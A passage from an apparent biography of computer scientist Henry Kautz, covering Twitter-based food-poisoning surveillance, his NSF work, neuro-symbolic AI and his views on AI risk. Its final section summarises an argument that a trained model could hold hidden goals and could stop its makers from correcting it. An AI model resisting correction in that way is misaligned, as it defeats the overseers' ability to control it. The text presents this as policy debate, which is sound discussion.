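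A stronger test followed in Las Vegas, which Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues described in *Deploying nEmesis* (2017). Nevada requires health officials to inspect restaurants at least once a year, and owners can roughly predict when an inspector will come. The researchers wanted to direct inspectors to places where customers were already falling ill. nEmesis worked in four steps:

1. It collected public tweets that carried a location in the Las Vegas area, about 15,900 a day from 3,600 people.
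2. It matched each tweet sent within 50 metres of a food venue to the nearest one, and assumed that the author had eaten there. This gave about 600 people a day.
3. It collected everything those people tweeted over the following days, wherever they were, because most restaurant customers in Las Vegas are tourists who may fall ill after going home. The article gives this period as five days in one place and two weeks in another.
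4. It scored these later tweets for signs of food poisoning and ranked the venues by the number of apparent cases.

The program learned to score tweets from 8,000 examples, each labelled by five online workers. It gave every word and short phrase a weight and added up the weights in each tweet. "Stomach" had a weight of 1.76, "threw up" 0.63 and "sick of being" −0.60. A total above 1 counted as a report of illness. On 10,000 other tweets, the program found 96% of the reports of illness, and 75% of the tweets it flagged were correct. The second figure was probably lower in everyday use, because the test set must have contained a much higher share of these reports than ordinary tweets do. Only about one tweet in 2,500 reports such an illness, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about four, too few to measure a rate of 96%.

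The trial did not depend on that figure. From January to March 2015, staff at the Southern Nevada Health District checked the ranking every day and chose flagged venues to inspect. They paired each with a control venue of similar location, size, cuisine and permit type. The same inspector visited both without knowing which was which. Across 142 venues, the flagged ones averaged nine demerits and the controls six. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.019).

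The article's headline claim, that nEmesis was 64% more effective at finding problem venues, is weaker. Eleven flagged venues received a grade of C or worse, compared with seven controls, which is 57% more. The 64% appears to come from dividing seven by eleven. With about 71 venues in each group, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also estimated that using nEmesis for all inspections in Las Vegas would prevent more than 9,000 cases of food poisoning a year. They assumed that each additional problem venue would otherwise have caused an outbreak of average size, affecting 17.8 people. This implies more than 500 prevented outbreaks a year, whereas the health district had averaged 7.3 illness investigations in the same three months of previous years. The estimate looks far too high, even allowing for the many outbreaks that go unreported.

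The inspections found a seafood business operating without a permit and a food handler working while ill. Illness investigations fell to five during the trial, from eleven in the same months of 2014, but the Southern Nevada Health District could not determine whether the drop was statistically significant. In *Social Media Foodborne Illness Surveillance* (2016), the district concluded that the system was effective at flagging venues and planned a full launch with a grant from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

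### Twitter911 and the privacy objection

Kautz then tested whether tweets could help emergency crews by giving them an early view of the scene, and reported that they could not. In *Twitter911: A Cautionary Tale* (2017), Zaman, Hossain and Kautz examined 14,951 fire dispatches from six months in Monroe County, New York, which includes Rochester. They read all 14,032 tweets they found that were sent within a quarter of a mile of a fire and half an hour of the dispatch. About 93% had nothing to do with a fire, and most of the rest came from emergency services or repeated official and news reports. Only 29 would have been useful, or 35 counting tweets sent after the fire was out. Searching a wider area or a longer period turned up no more eyewitness reports.

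Only about 3.5% of tweets carried a location, and the rest might have included useful ones, so the researchers searched by keyword for tweets about two large emergencies in New York City. After a crane collapsed in Manhattan in 2016, they found 4,899 tweets from mobile phones. Two were definitely from eyewitnesses, and emergency crews were already visible in both. They found no matching tweets from the first 23 minutes after a gas explosion in 2015.

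Zaman and colleagues suggested that people tweet more about what affects them personally than about what they see. That would explain why nEmesis found a signal and Twitter911 did not, since food poisoning happens to the person tweeting. The study also exposed a weakness in nEmesis, which could place people in restaurants only if their tweets included a location. The share of tweets with a location fell significantly after April 2015, just after the Las Vegas trial ended.

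nEmesis is also open to an objection on privacy. People entered its database by tweeting near a restaurant, without agreeing to take part in a health study. The program then followed their posts for days and estimated whether they were ill, and health officials could read the tweets it flagged. In its defence, the tweets were public, the officials used them to choose restaurants, and the researchers offered to share the data only in anonymised form. Even so, someone who complains online about a stomach ache would not expect a health department to connect it with where they had lunch. Users of Opportunity Knocks, by contrast, carried the tracker themselves and got the benefit. Kautz had worked on privacy in earlier projects, including a 2008 system for recognising household activities from people's silhouettes. The method behind nEmesis could equally be used to follow people who had visited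 a clinic or a political meeting, and Kautz himself later warned about inferring people's beliefs from phone data.

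## The National Science Foundation, Virginia and his public views on AI, 2018–2026

### Directing a federal funding division

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, made Kautz director of its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems from June 11, 2018. The division funds work in artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction and data science. Wright (2018) reported in *NSF/CISE Appoints Dr. Henry Kautz as Division Director* that he took over from Howard Wactlar, who had been acting director since February 2017. Kautz came under a scheme that lets universities lend staff to federal agencies, and he kept his rank as a professor at the University of Rochester. The university expected him back after three years, but he stayed at the NSF until 2022.

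An NSF division director helps write calls for proposals, oversees application reviews and award decisions, and works on strategy with other NSF officials. According to his CV, Kautz managed a budget of $230 million and 36 scientific and administrative staff. When he took the job, he told his university that most of the changes from AI and data science were for the good, but that "this kind of technology can also be used for unethical purposes". He hoped to steer research towards the benefits.

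His largest project there was the National AI Research Institutes, a programme of university centres that each receive about $20 million over five years. Some work on the foundations of AI and others on its use in a particular field, such as farming or education. The NSF and the Department of Agriculture announced the first seven in August 2020, and eleven more followed in July 2021. The eighteen centres cost about $72 million a year, almost a third of the division's budget, so Kautz spent part of his time finding partners to help fund them. These included the federal departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and Education, along with Google, Amazon, IBM, Intel and Accenture.

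The programme continued after he left. In July 2025 the NSF announced another $100 million for five institutes and a shared hub, with contributions from Intel and the bank Capital One. The eleven grants from 2021 were due to run out in 2026 unless the NSF extended or renewed them. Kautz has since been one of the leaders of a proposal from several universities for a new institute under the programme.

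He also co-chaired the working group that coordinates AI research across federal agencies, and co-edited the 2019 update of the government's strategic plan for AI research. The original 2016 plan had seven strategies, including long-term investment in basic research, work on safety and security, and shared public datasets. The update kept all seven and added an eighth, to expand partnerships between government, universities and industry. The Institutes put that strategy into practice on a large scale. Kautz also led the creation of a robotics programme run jointly with the NSF's engineering directorate, and briefed bodies including NASA, the Federal Trade Commission and the US Army's cyber command on where AI research was going.

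The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and AAAI gave Kautz their 2018 Allen Newell Award, which is for work that has breadth within computer science or connects it to other disciplines. At its 2020 conference, AAAI gave him its Distinguished Service Award and the Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Lecture Award. On his home page, Kautz calls himself a fellow of AAAI, the IEEE (the main engineering society) and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. "IEEE" is probably a slip, because his CV, the NSF's letter and Rochester's 2018 announcement all list the ACM instead.

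### Virginia and tools for language models

In 2023 Kautz was a senior adviser at Science & Technology Futures in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he planned new funding programmes in AI for science. He interviewed 50 leading researchers using AI in fields from neuroscience to materials science, and asked what held them back. Some obstacles were shortages of money and infrastructure, but he also looked for ways around bottlenecks that traditional academic culture had created. Since 2022 he has also advised AIM Intelligent Machines on automated planning. The Seattle company makes earthmovers drive themselves, and its chief executive is Adam Sadilek, Kautz's former student and co-author on nEmesis.

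Kautz became a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia in 2024. He is also Co-Director of AI Research for the whole university, a post in the provost's office. He created a course on AI for healthcare and continued to study what people's online behaviour reveals about their health. He still works with Selman. rankdblp's list of his publications, *Henry A. Kautz*, includes a 2025 paper they wrote with three colleagues in a journal on electronic circuits, 37 years after their first paper together.

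His main project on reasoning belongs to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The project aims to enable large language models to use formal reasoning tools, according to the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which lists Kautz's 2025 article *Tools Are All You Need* among the project's papers. One such tool is Schema, a small language he wrote for stating problems in first-order logic about a fixed, finite set of objects. A compiler turns the statements into a propositional formula for a SAT solver. Kautz (2026) reports in the notes for his spring 2026 course on AI agents that a leading language model can learn to translate English word problems into Schema from instructions and examples in its prompt.

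An invented example shows what each part contributes. The problem is whether a hotel with 11 rooms can give 12 guests separate rooms. First-order logic expresses this in two short statements: every guest has a room, and no two guests have the same room. The language model has to write only these two statements. The propositional version needs 132 variables, one for each pairing of a guest with a room. The first statement becomes 12 clauses and the second becomes 726, one for each pair of guests and each room.

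The question includes no rule against strangers sharing a hotel room. People assume one without noticing, but if the language model leaves it out, the solver will put two guests in one room and report success. Kautz regards this kind of missing background knowledge as a central challenge for systems like Schema, and suggested that his students build an agent to find it and add it to the formula. The same problem limited symbolic AI in the 1980s, when his plan libraries had to be complete before a program could reason from them. Language models are trained on enough text to capture how hotels work, so they are a plausible source of the knowledge that programmers once had to write down by hand.

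The hotel question is also hard for the solver. A person can count and see at once that the answer is no, but clause learning amounts to proof by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into a third. Resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of guests. Much shorter proofs exist if the prover may define new variables, but there is no good program for choosing them. Kautz proposed that a language model suggest the definitions and an ordinary solver do the proof. He warned students that a method that always worked would settle a major open question in complexity theory, and advised them to look for particular patterns instead. Another project on his list, a team of agents that improvises a play directed by another agent, is closer to the plays he wrote at Johns Hopkins.

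In 2026 Kautz was also one of 19 authors of a paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It is probably the expanded version of *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), since the survey's five authors are all among the 19. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a program get the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to that answer. For example, some programs for detecting pneumonia relied on metal markers that certain hospitals place in their X-rays instead of signs of the disease.

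Such errors are easy to miss because training usually minimises the average error. Suppose a program sees 500 X-rays of pneumonia, 475 of them with a marker, and 500 of healthy lungs, 25 of them with one. If it looks only at the marker, it is right 95% of the time and wrong about every pneumonia patient whose X-ray has no marker. One remedy that Ye and colleagues describe is to divide the data into groups by diagnosis and marker, and train the program to reduce its error on whichever group it handles worst:

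worst-group error = max over groups g of (average error on g).

This normally requires a record of which images contain a marker. Often nobody knows in advance what the misleading feature will be, so many newer methods try to discover the groups automatically.

### The Third AI Summer

Kautz gave the Engelmore lecture in New York on February 10, 2020, and published it as an article in *AI Magazine* in 2022. AI researchers call periods of enthusiasm and generous funding "summers", and the slumps after them "winters". In *The Third AI Summer*, Kautz (2020) said that the first summer rested on optimism about general methods of problem solving, the second on knowledge that experts entered by hand, and the third on machine learning. He added that the stakes were now incalculably higher. In slides with the same title for a summer school in Taipei, Kautz (2021) dated the first summer from 1948 to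 1966 and the winter after it from 1967 to 1977. He also argued that each summer had produced lasting insights. His own career suggests that winters could be productive too, since he and Selman developed WalkSAT and planning as satisfiability in the 1990s, during the second winter.

He thought a third collapse in funding was unlikely, and as of December 2026 none has come. Companies are spending far more on AI than they did when he spoke. Early AI research depended on a few government agencies and suffered badly when they lost patience, whereas developers now sell their systems directly to the public. Kautz's course notes, for example, recommend that students pay $17 a month for an AI coding assistant, a product that did not exist in 2020. But it is too early to know whether he was right. If the third summer began with the deep learning breakthroughs around 2012, it has lasted 14 years, compared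 with 18 for the first by Kautz's dates. Much of today's spending is also based on expected future sales, so investors could cut back sharply even if the technology kept improving.

The best-known part of the lecture is a classification of ways to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. It has six types:

- A neural network takes in symbols, such as words, and produces symbols, as in machine translation.
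- A symbolic program calls a neural network for help. AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, searches through possible moves and uses networks to judge positions.
- A neural network turns raw input such as a photograph into symbols, and a separate program reasons about them.
- Symbolic knowledge goes into the training. A network can learn to solve equations from examples that algebra software has generated.
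- Logical rules determine part of the structure of the network itself.
- A neural system contains a symbolic reasoner and uses it when a problem calls for careful deduction.

Kautz considered the last design the most promising. He compared it to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The system would rely mostly on a neural network, as people rely mostly on intuition, and use exact reasoning when needed.

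By October 2024 he was asking whether this had already happened. The University of Virginia's *Talks* page lists a talk he gave that month at a logic programming conference in Dallas, "Neuro-Symbolic AI, or, Are We Already There?" Language models could by then call calculators and search engines, and write and run programs. A model that sends a Schema formula to a SAT solver comes close to the last type on his list, though the solver is a separate program and not part of the network. The forecast was good in that respect, but less good about how much a neural network could do without help, because language models have also become much better at working through problems step by step in ordinary text.

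### Dangers overstated and overlooked

In the same lecture, Kautz said that people worried too much about face recognition and autonomous weapons, and that superintelligence was remote. He thought other dangers deserved more attention: inferring people's beliefs from their phone data, selling artificial friends to children, and environmental destruction driven by AI.

Kautz knew the methods behind his warning about phones well. His GPS studies in Seattle had shown how much a program could learn about a person's habits from a month of location data. While he was at the NSF, his group at Rochester published papers on detecting depression, low self-esteem and violence by a partner from people's search histories. Political or religious beliefs are not obviously harder to infer than these.

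The danger comes from adding up clues that mean little by themselves. If the clues are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ,

where each likelihood ratio LR is how much more common a clue is among people who hold the belief than among people who do not. In an invented case, one person in a hundred belongs to a banned political movement, and a phone supplies ten clues, each twice as common among members. The odds rise from 1 in 99 to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Real clues overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But a phone records thousands of them, and an authoritarian government may not mind some mistakes.

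Kautz raised the issue of artificial friends almost three years before ChatGPT came out. They have since become common. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

The dangers he played down look more serious now. A month before the lecture, police in Detroit arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because face recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with their operators. Face recognition is also hard to separate from the danger Kautz put first, since software that can identify everyone at a meeting is another source of evidence about what they believe.

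### The argument over superintelligence

In 2020 Kautz treated superintelligence as a distant prospect, but by 2025 his view had changed. That September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In slides on the ethics of AI, Kautz disputed the book's conclusions but granted that superintelligence "may well be coming and might be dangerous". Between 2020 and 2025, language models had gone from producing passable paragraphs to writing software and helping to prove theorems. Kautz's 2026 course notes include a bibliography of recent mathematical breakthroughs made with a proof checker.

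Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI systems, which Soares described as "grown not crafted" in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). Engineers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training. They do not specify the model's goals, and nobody can read those goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. People now satisfy that taste with calorie-free sweeteners, which defeats its purpose. A model trained to be helpful could likewise end up pursuing something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

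Engineers find and repair such faults in ordinary software after its release. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would get no second attempt at superintelligence, because a system much more capable than its makers could prevent them from correcting it. They also expect a system with almost any goal to find uses for the resources people need to live. They therefore want an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

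Kautz proposed banning specific harmful uses of AI instead, and funding good ones. A legislature can define the sale of artificial companions to children and check whether companies have stopped, without first deciding what counts as progress towards superintelligence. Medical research could go on as before. A worldwide ban on a line of research, by contrast, would need rival governments to agree and inspectors who could tell forbidden projects from permitted ones.

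Kautz also had good reason to write "might", because the book's argument has several steps and each could be wrong. Suppose superintelligence would kill everyone only if four things were true: training gives it the wrong goals, nobody notices in time, it can overpower all opposition, and its goals leave no room for people. If each has a probability of 80% given the ones before, the chance of all four is about 41%. That is well short of the near-certainty in the book's title, although no sensible government would accept a risk of that size.

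Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument is a strong reply to the proposal itself. A ban on uses can work only if the people who run a system control what it does, and the two argue that the people running a superintelligence would not. A company could train a model solely to find new medicines, the kind of use Kautz wants to fund, and still lose control of it. By the time anyone saw a harmful use to ban, it could be too late to enforce the ban.

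Bans on certain uses of AI suit the dangers Kautz listed in 2020, in which people do harm with systems that work as intended, but they do little about the danger he conceded in 2025, which could arise while a system is still being built. Governments would also need rules on development to address that danger, such as tests that a model must pass before its makers train a more capable one. Such rules would be compatible with Kautz's proposal and could stop well short of the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want.
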